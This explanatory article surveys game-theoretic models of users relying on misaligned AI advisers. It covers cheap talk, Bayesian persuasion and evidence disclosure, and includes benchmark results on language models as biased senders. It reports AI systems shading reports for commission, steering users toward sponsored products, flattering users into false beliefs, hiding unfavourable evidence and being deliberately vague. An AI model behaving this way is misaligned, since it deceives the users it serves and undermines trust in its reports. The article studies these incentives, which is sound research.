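# How a user can gain from an imperfectly aligned AI: game-theoretic models

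## What it means to gain from an AI that wants something else

Game-theoretic models of misaligned AI describe a person who relies on an AI system that knows more than she does, or can do more, but pursues a different objective. They derive from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party depends on the work or advice of another who has his own interests. For example, a house seller who knows what her estate agent earns from a quick sale may still be glad to have an agent. Researchers use the AI models to study the rules under which a user who anticipates the AI's objective, and responds to it, ends up better off.

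### Two players, two objectives

The simplest model has two players, a user and an AI, and a state of the world that the AI knows more about than the user does. The user's payoff u(a, s) depends on the action a and the state s, and a higher number means an outcome she prefers. The AI has its own payoff function, v, and is misaligned if v ranks some outcomes differently from u. The size of the numbers doesn't matter, so an AI whose payoff was always twice the user's would make the choices she would make and counts as aligned. The difference may be small, as when a travel assistant cares a little more about punctuality than the traveller does, or total, so that whatever helps the user lowers the AI's payoff.

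Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, define misalignment as a gap between the reward function that drives an AI's behaviour and the true welfare of the people concerned. They expect such gaps to be routine because, as with contracts between people, nobody can foresee every contingency or afford to write them all down. One of their examples, taken from the economics of incentives, is a garage that pays its mechanics for completed repairs because these are easier to count than honest diagnoses. This gives the mechanics a reason to tell customers that their cars need work when they don't.

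None of this requires an AI to want things as a person does. An AI acts strategically if a modeller treats it as choosing whatever serves its objective. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, argue that training leads an AI to act "as though it is maximizing some implicit preferences", and that this is enough to model it as a player in a game. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it merely does well by its own reward function while doing worse by the human's, and strongly strategic if it could rewrite its rewards or manipulate people to protect those rewards. Most of the models require only a weakly strategic AI.

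The objective may also come from the company that runs the system. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of advertising and subscriptions on AI platforms, gives the example of a sponsored comparison that favours a product which suits the user less well. OpenAI gives an assurance in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that advertisements do not influence the answers. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended an earlier experiment to test what happens when an operator does steer the answers. They told each model that it was the booking assistant of a travel site with sponsoring airlines, and gave it two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The experiment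 shows models following such instructions, though not how many providers give them. A user who asks for the table is a strategic user, someone who takes the AI's objective into account when she decides what to ask, tell, believe, accept or delegate.

### Moves, promises and beliefs

A player's best response is the choice that gives her the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. If everyone else takes the main road, a driver's best response may be to take the back road. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain because a driver who switched sides alone would risk a collision.

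Commitment means fixing one's behaviour in advance, in a way that others can observe and rely on, as a shop does when it prints its returns policy on the receipt. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first and the follower responds after seeing the commitment, as when a supermarket posts its prices and shoppers then decide what to buy. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the uses of these games in AI training, where, for instance, the language model leads and the model that scores its answers follows. The modeller's choice of leader matters. Where players interact repeatedly, the leader is typically a platform, but in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) the user leads by committing to a way of behaving, and the algorithm responds.

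The last two terms describe belief. If someone gives rain a 30% chance at breakfast and an 80% chance after seeing the sky, her prior is 0.3 and her posterior is 0.8. Bayes' rule determines how much she should update, and to apply it she must know how often such a sky appears on days that stay dry. With an AI adviser, the user must similarly know its reporting rule, which is how often it sends each message in each state.

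### Two benchmarks

Whether a user gains from an AI depends on the benchmark. Suppose she owns a machine that is faulty with probability 0.3. She earns 1 for the right decision (repairing a faulty machine or leaving a sound one alone) and 0 for the wrong one. Without advice, she does best to leave the machine alone, which is right 70% of the time, so her expected payoff is 0.7. This is her acting-alone benchmark. An honest expert who can always identify a fault would raise her expected payoff to 1. This is the aligned-AI benchmark, the expected payoff she would get from an equally capable AI that shared her objective exactly.

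Suppose she now consults an AI with the mechanics' incentive. It detects every fault, but its provider earns a commission on repairs, and it reports one in five sound machines as faulty. It therefore reports "faulty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Given that report, the probability of a fault is 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68, which is above one half, so she repairs. If the AI reports "sound", the machine is certainly sound and she leaves it alone. Her expected payoff is 0.86, well above what she gets alone but below what she would get with the honest expert.

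### Why free advice cannot hurt on average

The gain of 0.16 depends on the numbers, but the absence of a loss does not. Let the user know the AI's reporting rule, update correctly and keep the decision. Alone, she picks the single action with the best average payoff; call it a₀. With advice, she picks the best action separately after each message m. One of the things she can do after each message is to stick with a₀, so for every m

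max over a of E[u(a, s) | m] ≥ E[u(a₀, s) | m].

Averaging both sides over the messages, weighted by their probabilities, gives her expected payoff with advice on the left. The right side becomes E[u(a₀, s)], her expected payoff alone, because her posteriors average to the prior. Her expected payoff with advice is therefore at least as high as her expected payoff alone. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) works through the same steps for a finite number of states, and *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) presents a version of the result as a simple case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell.

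*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) explains the inequality with a table like the one below. Each cell is the probability that the message arrives and the action is right.

| | AI reports "faulty" | AI reports "sound" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Leave | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Acting alone, the user must choose one row, and the better row is worth 0.70. With advice, she can choose the best cell in each column, and here those cells are worth 0.30 and 0.56, or 0.86 in total. The best cells always add up to at least as much as any single row.

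The same fact can be seen by plotting the user's best expected payoff against her belief p that the machine is faulty. The curve is the larger of p and 1 − p, a V with its lowest point at one half. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses the general version, in which this curve is convex for any single decision-maker and information spreads her posterior beliefs around the prior. Because the curve is convex, that spread can raise her average payoff but cannot lower it.

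The AI's payoff v does not appear in the argument, so the protection holds whether the AI is slightly misaligned or wholly hostile. A user who understands a hostile adviser can always ignore it. In Bayesian persuasion she knows the reporting rule because the adviser commits to it beforehand, while in cheap talk nobody commits and she has to infer the rule from the equilibrium. The protection also requires that the advice take none of her money or time, because either would be subtracted from her payoff.

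But an AI that cannot hurt a user may still not help her. Immorlica and colleagues give an example in which the AI never reports anything false. A shopper can buy a safe product worth 0 to her, or a second product with two features, each present or absent with equal chance. The second product is worth 2 if both features are present and −1 otherwise. The AI knows both features but can report only one. Its training rewards advice that looks useful when she receives it, so it reports a present feature whenever there is one. If she understands this, she learns from such a report only that at least one feature is present. Her expected value from buying the second product is then 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, the same as from the safe product. An aligned AI that could also report only one feature would report an absent one whenever there was one. She would then buy the second product only when both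 features were present, which happens a quarter of the time, so her expected value would be 1/4 × 2 = 0.5.

### Four ways to lose the protection

The proof leans on each of its assumptions, and an ordinary user of an AI system may not satisfy them. She can fall below her acting-alone benchmark in four ways:

1. She misjudges the AI's reporting rule.
2. She reasons imperfectly.
3. She hands over the decision.
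4. Third parties react to her having the AI.

Perhaps the most familiar way for a user to lose is to misjudge the AI's reporting rule. If the repair AI reports a sound machine as faulty 60% of the time instead of 20%, a user who knows this ignores the report and still gets 0.7. A user who believes the AI is honest repairs whenever it reports a fault and gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a mistake of this kind over long conversations. The simulated user updates her beliefs perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. In fact, in a fraction of its replies, the chatbot picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. She became 99% confident of a falsehood within 100 rounds in half of all conversations when every reply was of this kind, and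 almost never when none were.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her and estimated how much from its behaviour. She went wrong far less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when flattery made up between 10% and 50% of the replies. This is consistent with the proof, because an informed user can gain on average and still end up confidently wrong in some conversations. The proof compares her average payoff with having no adviser, whereas the simulation counts the conversations that end badly and compares that count with the one for an impartial chatbot.

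Imperfect reasoning can hurt a user even when she knows the AI's reporting rule. With the AI that raises false alarms 60% of the time, a user might correctly see that a report of "faulty" is more likely to come from a faulty machine than from a sound one, but forget that most machines are sound. She then repairs the machine and also gets 0.58. People do seem to handle advice by rules of thumb. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, found that people given two AI recommendations blended both with their own first guess, which kept about a third of the weight. Blending is sensible when the sources are honest but noisy, but it is a poor defence against a source with its own agenda, because the user needs to work out what its reports imply given that agenda instead of averaging them.

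A user who lets the AI decide, which economists call delegation, can no longer ignore it, and the first step of the proof assumes that she can. If the repair AI always repairs, she gets 0.3. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) contains a formal counterpart for a cautious decision-maker who judges each plan by its lowest expected payoff over a set of priors. Free information cannot hurt her if she may disregard it, but it can if she must act on it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports on real AI agents that negotiated with their user present. In 14.3% of runs, the agent misbehaved toward that user at least once. This figure does not measure loss, and substantive input from the user raised the payout in the same experiments, so we cannot infer from it whether anyone would have done better alone.

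The proof assumes that other people's behavior stays fixed when the user takes advice, but they may respond to it. Immorlica and colleagues describe a professor who writes recommendation letters for students, half of them strong and half typical. The effort of writing a strong letter lowers her payoff by 4, and she gains 10 if a strong student is hired and 6 if a typical one is. In the equilibrium where letters carry information, the employer hires on two thirds of strong letters and the professor's expected payoff is 4/3. Suppose an AI reduces the effort of a strong letter from 4 to 1. Strong letters for typical students would then be more worthwhile to write, so the employer grows more sceptical and hires on only one strong letter in six. The professor's expected payoff drops to 1/3. She loses even though the AI is not misaligned, because she cannot commit to writing her letters unaided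 and the employer knows it.

Other advisers can react as well. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, a human adviser who can predict what the user's personal AI will recommend shifts his own recommendation the opposite way. If she is certain to consult the AI, he cancels its influence completely, and her decision lands on his target just as it would have without it. That is harmless if his target is the truth and bad luck if it is his commission. (The user in this model takes every recommendation at face value, so she is misjudging a rule too.)

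Such reactions can also hurt a fully rational user. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) constructs a game in which a listener who gives one of two states probability μ expects a payoff of 2 − 3μ when μ is below one half and 2μ otherwise. At exactly one half, she expects 1. If preliminary research would move her to 0.45 or 0.55 with equal chance, she expects 0.65 or 1.1 respectively, which averages 0.875. The research lowers her expected payoff because the speaker's behaviour changes with her beliefs, so her payoff curve is no longer convex.

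### The weak claim and the strong claim

"The user gains from a misaligned AI" can therefore mean that she does better than she would alone (the weak claim) or better than she would with an aligned AI of equal ability (the strong claim). The repair AI with 20% false alarms satisfies the weak claim but not the strong one, which no AI could satisfy in that example because nobody can earn more than 1. Each of the nine cases that follow is judged against both claims. Some come close to satisfying the strong claim but don't. For example, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives conditions under which several AIs, each misaligned in its own way, serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned one would.

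The strong claim, that a user can do better with a misaligned AI than with an aligned one, is false for a user who meets all the assumptions of the proof. An aligned AI could send the same messages as a misaligned one, and would have reason to if those served her best. She therefore cannot do worse with the aligned AI, provided there is no confusion about what the messages mean. A misaligned AI can be better for her only if one of the assumptions fails. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which a user sometimes picks the wrong item from the options an algorithm presents. She does better if the algorithm's ranking swaps two items that she values least than if it matches her own ranking exactly, but she does worse if the swap involves her favourite.

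## An adviser with a bias that cannot prove what it says

Suppose the repair AI chooses what to report instead of following a fixed rule. It knows whether the machine is faulty. It earns 1 if the user makes the right decision, plus a bonus of b if she repairs the machine. This is cheap talk, so she cannot check what it reports.

If the machine is faulty, the AI gets 1 + b from a repair and nothing if she leaves the machine alone, so it wants a repair, as she does. If the machine is sound, it gets b from a repair and 1 if she leaves the machine alone. As long as b is at most 1, the AI never prefers a different action from hers once it knows the state, so it has no reason to lie. She can follow its reports and get 1, the same as she would get with an honest expert. The AI is still misaligned, because it would rather she repair a sound machine than neglect a faulty one, while she minds both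 mistakes equally.

When b exceeds 1, the AI wants a repair whatever the state. If some report led her to repair, it would make that report every time, and a report that it makes every time tells her nothing. She would then leave the machine alone, as she does without advice, so its word is worthless and she gets 0.7. Her payoff drops from 1 to 0.7 as b passes 1, with nothing in between. (An AI that raises a false alarm on one sound machine in five fits this game only if b is exactly 1. With a larger bonus, it would have to commit to that rule in advance.)

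The threshold of 1 also depends on the AI being certain. If its evidence leaves it with a probability q that the machine is faulty, it prefers a repair whenever q + b is greater than 1 − q. With a bonus of 0.5, it prefers a repair whenever q is above 0.25, but she wants one only when q is above 0.5. So a bonus below 1 can still do harm when the AI is unsure.

### Why the adviser has to be vague

Many decisions have more than two options, and then even a tiny bias interferes with communication. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In the version that most later work uses, the state ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Here, ω is the share of the machine's parts that are worn, and a is the share that the user replaces. Her loss is (a − ω)², so she wants to replace exactly as many parts as are worn. The AI's loss is (a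 − ω − b)², which is lowest when she replaces slightly more than that, and b now measures the difference. Without advice, she does best to replace half the parts, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The user cannot trust an exact number from the AI. If b is 0.04 and she believes whatever the AI reports, then at ω = 0.40 it will report 0.44 and get exactly what it wants. If she learns to subtract 0.04, it will add 0.08. No reporting rule that reveals the state exactly can be an equilibrium, because the AI would always gain by sending the message for a slightly higher state.

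A vague report can be credible because exaggerating it would change the user's response by a large amount, possibly more than the AI wants. Suppose b is 0.12 and the AI can report only "low", meaning ω is below 0.26, or "high". The user responds by replacing 0.13 of the parts after "low" and 0.63 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. If ω is 0.20, the AI would like her to replace ω + b = 0.32. She would replace 0.19 too few after "low" and 0.31 too many after "high", so the AI truthfully reports "low".

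The boundary of 0.26 comes from an indifference condition. Suppose the AI divides the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals with boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_N = 1, and names the interval that contains ω. The user's best response to interval j is its midpoint, a_j. If ω lies exactly on a boundary, the AI must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. Otherwise, it would also prefer one of them slightly beyond the boundary, and the boundary would not hold. It is indifferent when its ideal action is halfway between the two responses:

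t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1})/2.

Replacing each a_j with the midpoint of its interval and rearranging gives

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. An AI that wants more parts replaced gives its most precise reports when few parts are worn and its vaguest when many are, which is when its reports are most suspect.

The lengths must add up to 1. If the first interval has length ℓ, the sum is Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, and ℓ can be positive only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest N that satisfies this inequality is the maximum number of intervals. Within an interval of length L, the user's expected squared error is L²/12, and the state falls there with probability L, so her total expected loss is the sum of L³/12 over all the intervals. Because the lengths are evenly spaced around their average of 1/N, the sum simplifies to

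1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose with N equal intervals. The second is the extra cost of their being unequal.

When b = 0.04, four intervals satisfy the inequality because 2 × 0.04 × 12 = 0.96, but five do not because 2 × 0.04 × 20 = 1.6. The four lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, and the expected loss is 1/192 + 0.0016 × 5, or about 0.013. When b = 0.12, only two intervals are possible and the expected loss is 1/48 + 0.0144, or about 0.035. Two intervals require 4b < 1, so the AI conveys nothing when b is 1/4 or more.

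| Bias b | Most intervals | Boundaries between them | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The user therefore does better than alone whenever b is below 1/4, and a small bias still leaves her most of the benefit. But she never does better than with an aligned AI, which would tell her ω and reduce her loss to zero. (The theorem that such equilibria exist is correct, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof and replaced it.)

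These are the best cases. There is always another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the AI's messages have nothing to do with the state and the user ignores them. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the user learns nothing from the messages and the AI can't influence her by sending different ones. There are also equilibria with fewer than the maximum number of intervals. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the AI learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that if they coordinate on it, the user does better the closer their preferences are. This shared preference gives them a reason to coordinate on that equilibrium but doesn't ensure that they will.

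The AI loses from vagueness as well. Its expected loss is always the user's loss plus b². At b = 0.04, that comes to about 0.015, when it would lose only 0.0016 if she knew the state exactly. It would be better off if it could commit to honesty, but in this game it has no way to do so. (She would also lose only 0.0016 if she let the AI decide for her.)

### Ways around the limit

The limit on the number of intervals depends on the AI sending only one message, over a reliable channel, and not minding lying. Relaxing any of these assumptions can help the user. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies a channel that sometimes replaces the adviser's message with a random one. It finds that a little of this noise can leave both sides better off at almost every level of bias.

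An earlier example, which Blume and colleagues credit to the economist Roger Myerson, shows how an unreliable channel can help. One player can send another a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and he sends it in only one of two states. If it arrives, the other player knows the state. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether he sent no pigeon or the pigeon got lost. Because a missing pigeon doesn't reveal the other state, he is willing to send none in that state, and both players do better than they would with a pigeon that always arrived.

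Blume and colleagues also describe a result by Krishna and Morgan, who let the two sides talk for an extra round in which their joint messages work like a lottery. If the lottery succeeds, the adviser reveals more, and if it fails, he says nothing further. Because he dislikes that risk, he reveals more in the first round. Other economists have added a cost of lying, or a few listeners who believe what they hear. With either change, the adviser's messages can reveal the state fully if it has no upper or lower limit. These two variations seem the most relevant to language models, whose developers train them to be honest.

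### Language models in the adviser's role

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, turned Crawford and Sobel's model into a benchmark. They told each language model the state, the bias and both payoff rules, and asked it to send the receiver one short message. They had registered a plan to test four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). They later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3), which work through a problem before they answer.

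Each model gave advice on the same 200 states at biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Of the three main versions of the instructions, one only stated the payoffs, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. Including some further tests, the study logged 39,569 messages.

The main measure was normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the messages always show which of twenty equal slices of the range contains the state and 0 if they show nothing about it. The table gives the average for all models except Llama, which broke the required format too often.

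| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they revealed far more than it allows. They tended to report the true state ω plus their bias b, rather than an interval. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed payoff or honesty.

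This helped the receiver, a statistical procedure fitted to the same model's other messages and the true states behind them, which learned to subtract the bias. At b = 0.12, the models' median loss was 0.0163, and they would have lost 0.0144 if the receiver had found the state exactly. The difference suggests that the receiver lost about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium. Even a user who believed every number would exceed the right number of replacement parts by only b and lose about 0.0144.

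I would hesitate to call these reports honest, though.

A self-interested adviser that expects the user to believe its number should add its bias to the true state. This failed here only because the receiver had seen enough true states to correct for the bias, and an ordinary user rarely has such a record.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models were able to play the equilibrium. They told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less often, and the four models without reasoning almost never did.

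A further test gave the models a number of intervals that was too high for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash instead named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 almost never did, so in the first test it may have been working out the equilibrium or only fitting a familiar formula to the number it was given.

The hint made things worse for both sides. It reduced the information in the messages in 30 of 32 combinations of model and bias, and it raised the model's own loss in 29. Vagueness helps the AI only against a user who would otherwise discount what she hears in a way that hurts the AI, and this receiver estimated the state as well as it could. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness helped them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite other researchers' simulations, in which AI agents trained inside the game itself tended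 to reveal less as their bias grew.

In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested this game in the laboratory and found that here, too, senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Receivers also relied on the messages more than they should, but average payoffs were still very close to the prediction.

### When disagreement makes an adviser work harder

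In the models so far, the adviser knew the state from the start, and its bias could only hurt the user. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), the adviser first has to work to learn the state. It can also prove what it says, because it can hide evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls this verifiable disclosure and contrasts it with cheap talk.

In Che and Kartik's model, the user and the adviser get the same payoff, −(a − ω)², from action a in state ω. Both regard the state as normally distributed with variance σ₀², but the user expects it to be 0 and the adviser expects it to be μ. Each knows the other's opinion but doesn't change their own because of it. The adviser chooses the probability p of finding a piece of evidence s, which equals the state plus noise of variance σ₁². The effort this takes lowers his payoff by c(p), and the user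 can't observe it or pay him for it.

Once they both see the evidence, her best action is ρs, where ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²) is the weight that the evidence deserves. He would prefer ρs + (1 − ρ)μ. The evidence has thus reduced their disagreement from μ to (1 − ρ)μ, and he expects it to do so by moving her towards his view. If she sees everything he finds, his gain from finding evidence is

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + (μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²),

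where σ̃² is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The first bracket is the value of knowing more, which a like-minded adviser also gets. The second is the value of persuading her, and it grows with the disagreement.

For example, let both variances be 1, so that ρ and σ̃² are both one half, and let the cost of effort be p²/(1 − p), a function that Che and Kartik use in a numerical example. A like-minded adviser gains 0.5 from finding evidence and searches until he has an 18% chance of finding it. An adviser who expects the state to be 1 gains 1.25 and searches until he has a 33% chance.

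If he can hide what he finds, he will hide evidence that would move her away from his view, unless it is so extreme that it changes his own mind. In the example, he hides any s between about −2.18 and −0.18, and she believes that any evidence he finds has a 39% chance of falling in that range. She anticipates this, so when he claims to have found nothing, she chooses −0.09 instead of 0. He dislikes that, which gives him a further reason to search for evidence he can show her, a motive Che and Kartik call avoiding prejudice.

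| Adviser | Chance of finding evidence | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.00 |
| Like-minded | 18% | 0.91 |
| Expects 1 and must show everything | 33% | 0.83 |
| Expects 1 and can hide evidence | 36% | 0.86 |

The user loses about 0.03 here from hidden evidence, but she gains more from the adviser's extra effort. Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is always better for her than none. When the difference is small, the adviser hides so little that the loss is negligible compared with the gain from his extra effort. If his chance of finding evidence doesn't depend on his effort, a like-minded adviser is best.

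The result also holds only if she knows the adviser's opinion and takes his evidence seriously. If she tends to dismiss evidence that surprises her, an adviser with an extreme opinion expects to be ignored and has less reason to search. He also has less reason to search if she lets him make the decision, because he no longer has to persuade anyone. For an AI, the cost of effort might be computing time that its provider pays for, and the user would have to be able to check the evidence, for example by rerunning a test.

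### Different opinions and different goals

An adviser who differs from the user only in opinion wants the same thing she does, so he is not misaligned in the usual sense. Che and Kartik also consider an adviser who shares her opinion but wants an action higher by b. He doesn't expect evidence to move her in his direction on average, so he has no persuasion motive. If she sees everything he finds, he searches as hard as a like-minded adviser. If he can hide evidence, he searches harder, to avoid her suspicion, but for a small bias the information he hides roughly offsets the benefit of the extra search. In one of their numerical examples, she prefers him to a like-minded adviser only if his bias is above about 1.4, twice the standard deviation of the state.

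A difference in goals can even cancel the harm from a difference in opinion. Suppose the adviser expects the state to be 2 but wants the action to be 1 lower than the state calls for. With the variances above, he and the user agree on what to do after any piece of evidence, so he hides nothing. He still has a 37% chance of finding evidence, and the user's expected loss falls to 0.82.

An adviser's goals also affect what he chooses to learn. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, extends Crawford and Sobel's model to an adviser who must spend money or effort to get information, and finds that he passes on everything he learns. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert can study what is best for himself or what is best for the user. He studies only what is best for himself if he makes the decision. If he advises the user instead, she discounts advice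 based on such research, which in some cases leads him to gather information equally useful to both.

With only two options, a different goal alone can make an adviser search harder. Che and Kartik discuss a jury model by Gerardi and Yariv in which the best juror to appoint is often one with a strong bias against the decision-maker's default. He dislikes the default, which will stand if nobody learns anything, so new information can only help him.

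The repair AI can show the same effect. Suppose inspecting the machine lowers the AI's payoff by 0.35, and the user can't see whether it has inspected. An AI that otherwise shared the user's payoff would get 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 if it inspected and 0.7 if it didn't, so it wouldn't inspect. An AI with a repair bonus of 0.3 gets 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.35 = 0.74 if it inspects and reports honestly. Without inspecting, it would get only 0.7 by calling the machine sound or 0.6 by calling it faulty. So it inspects, and the user gets 1 instead of 0.7.

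The bonus works only if it is between about 0.17 and 0.5. Below that range, it doesn't cover the AI's cost of inspecting, and above it, the AI would rather declare a fault without looking. The bonus helps the user by offsetting another misalignment, which is that the AI minds the cost of inspecting and she does not. An AI that shared her objective exactly would ignore that cost, inspect every machine and give her the same payoff of 1.

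## An adviser that fixes in advance what it will reveal

In cheap talk, the repair AI chooses its report after it has seen the machine, so it can't credibly promise to be honest. Suppose instead that its provider decides beforehand how often the AI will report "faulty" for each kind of machine, and the user knows these frequencies. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced this model, called Bayesian persuasion, in a paper of the same name.

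A deployed language model partly fits this description. Training fixes its weights before a given user asks it anything, and every user then gets answers from the same weights. A tester could ask it the same kind of question many times, compare the answers with the truth and publish the error rates. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of commitment include a school that adopts a grading policy and a drug company that must submit the design of a trial before it gathers any data.

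In other ways, the assumption of commitment fits AI poorly. A provider can replace the model overnight or add instructions that the user never sees, and few users keep a record of how often an AI was right. It helps to start with the case of perfect commitment.

### Why the AI keeps the whole gain

Suppose the AI gets 1 whenever the user repairs and 0 whenever she doesn't, whether or not the machine is faulty. As before, the machine is faulty with probability 0.3, so without advice she leaves it alone and the AI gets 0. If the AI reports honestly, she repairs 30% of the time and the AI gets 0.3 on average.

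The AI can do better by reporting every faulty machine as faulty, along with 3/7 of the sound ones. It then reports "faulty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and a machine reported as faulty is actually faulty with probability 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. This leaves her indifferent between repairing and not repairing, and the model assumes that she then does what the AI prefers. (The AI could make sure of this by raising slightly fewer false alarms.) So she repairs 60% of the time, and the AI gets twice what it would get by reporting honestly.

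The user makes the right decision on all the faulty machines (30% of the total) and on the sound machines that the AI reports as sound (another 40%). Her expected payoff is 0.7, the same as without advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers in their example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed his investigation to get convictions.

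The AI can't improve on this rule. More false alarms would lower her belief after an alarm to below 1/2, so she would stop repairing, and fewer would lose the AI some repairs. She gains nothing from the reports because her two possible posteriors, 0 with probability 0.4 and 1/2 with probability 0.6, both lie on the left arm of the V-shaped curve of her best payoff against her belief. That arm is straight, so her average payoff is the same as at the prior. She would gain only from a report that raised her belief above 1/2, and the AI has no reason to send one.

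A user who is exactly undecided should value a second opinion. Suppose she can test the machine with a device that is right 80% of the time. With the device alone she gets 0.8. If the AI doesn't expect the test and keeps to its rule, she gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. But an AI that expects the test would change its rule, a case Kamenica and Gentzkow's method also covers. Its best rule would leave her belief at 0.2 with probability 5/6 and at 0.8 with probability 1/6. She gets 0.8 at either belief, so the AI again adds nothing to what she could get with the device alone.

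### When commitment helps the user

This result depends on the AI wanting repairs regardless of the state. In the example with worn parts, the AI's expected loss was always the user's loss plus b². If it can commit, it therefore does best by minimizing her loss, which means revealing the worn share ω exactly, however large b is. Even at a bias of 0.25, where cheap talk conveyed nothing, her loss is now zero, as it would be with an aligned AI.

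Kamenica and Gentzkow find the boundary between these two cases with a model of a lobbyist and a politician. Translated to the worn parts, the AI wants her to replace αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed target and α measures how far its wishes follow the state. She replaces m, her expected value of ω after the report. The AI's expected payoff then works out as a constant plus

(2α − 1) × E[m²].

The more she learns, the more m varies and the larger E[m²] becomes. The AI therefore reveals everything if α is above 1/2 and nothing if α is below 1/2. The target ω* has no effect, because her average decision is the same whatever the AI reveals. An AI with an extreme target can still want the user's decision to track the facts, which is what matters to her.

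Closer alignment can also make the AI reveal less. Suppose a user minds a neglected fault more than a needless repair, so she repairs whenever the probability of a fault is at least 0.4. Her preferences are now closer to those of the AI that always prefers a repair, so it can raise false alarms on 64% of sound machines instead of 43%.

### When the commitment only partly holds

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender whose announced rule determines the report only some of the time. In its example, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes publishes whatever a political leader prefers. An AI's reports could similarly depart from its announced rule when an operator gives it hidden instructions.

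Suppose the repair AI follows its announced rule with probability x and otherwise reports "faulty" whatever the machine's condition. The user repairs when it reports "faulty" as long as the total rate of false alarms on sound machines is no more than 3/7. At x = 0.8, the reports made regardless of condition already produce a rate of 0.2, so the announced rule can have a false-alarm rate of at most 2/7. Once x falls below 4/7, the total rate exceeds 3/7 even if the announced rule is completely honest. She then ignores the AI, and it gets nothing. Her payoff is 0.7 in all these cases, provided that she knows x. If x is 0.8 but she believes that the AI always follows a rule with false alarms on 3/7 of sound machines, she gets only about 0.62.

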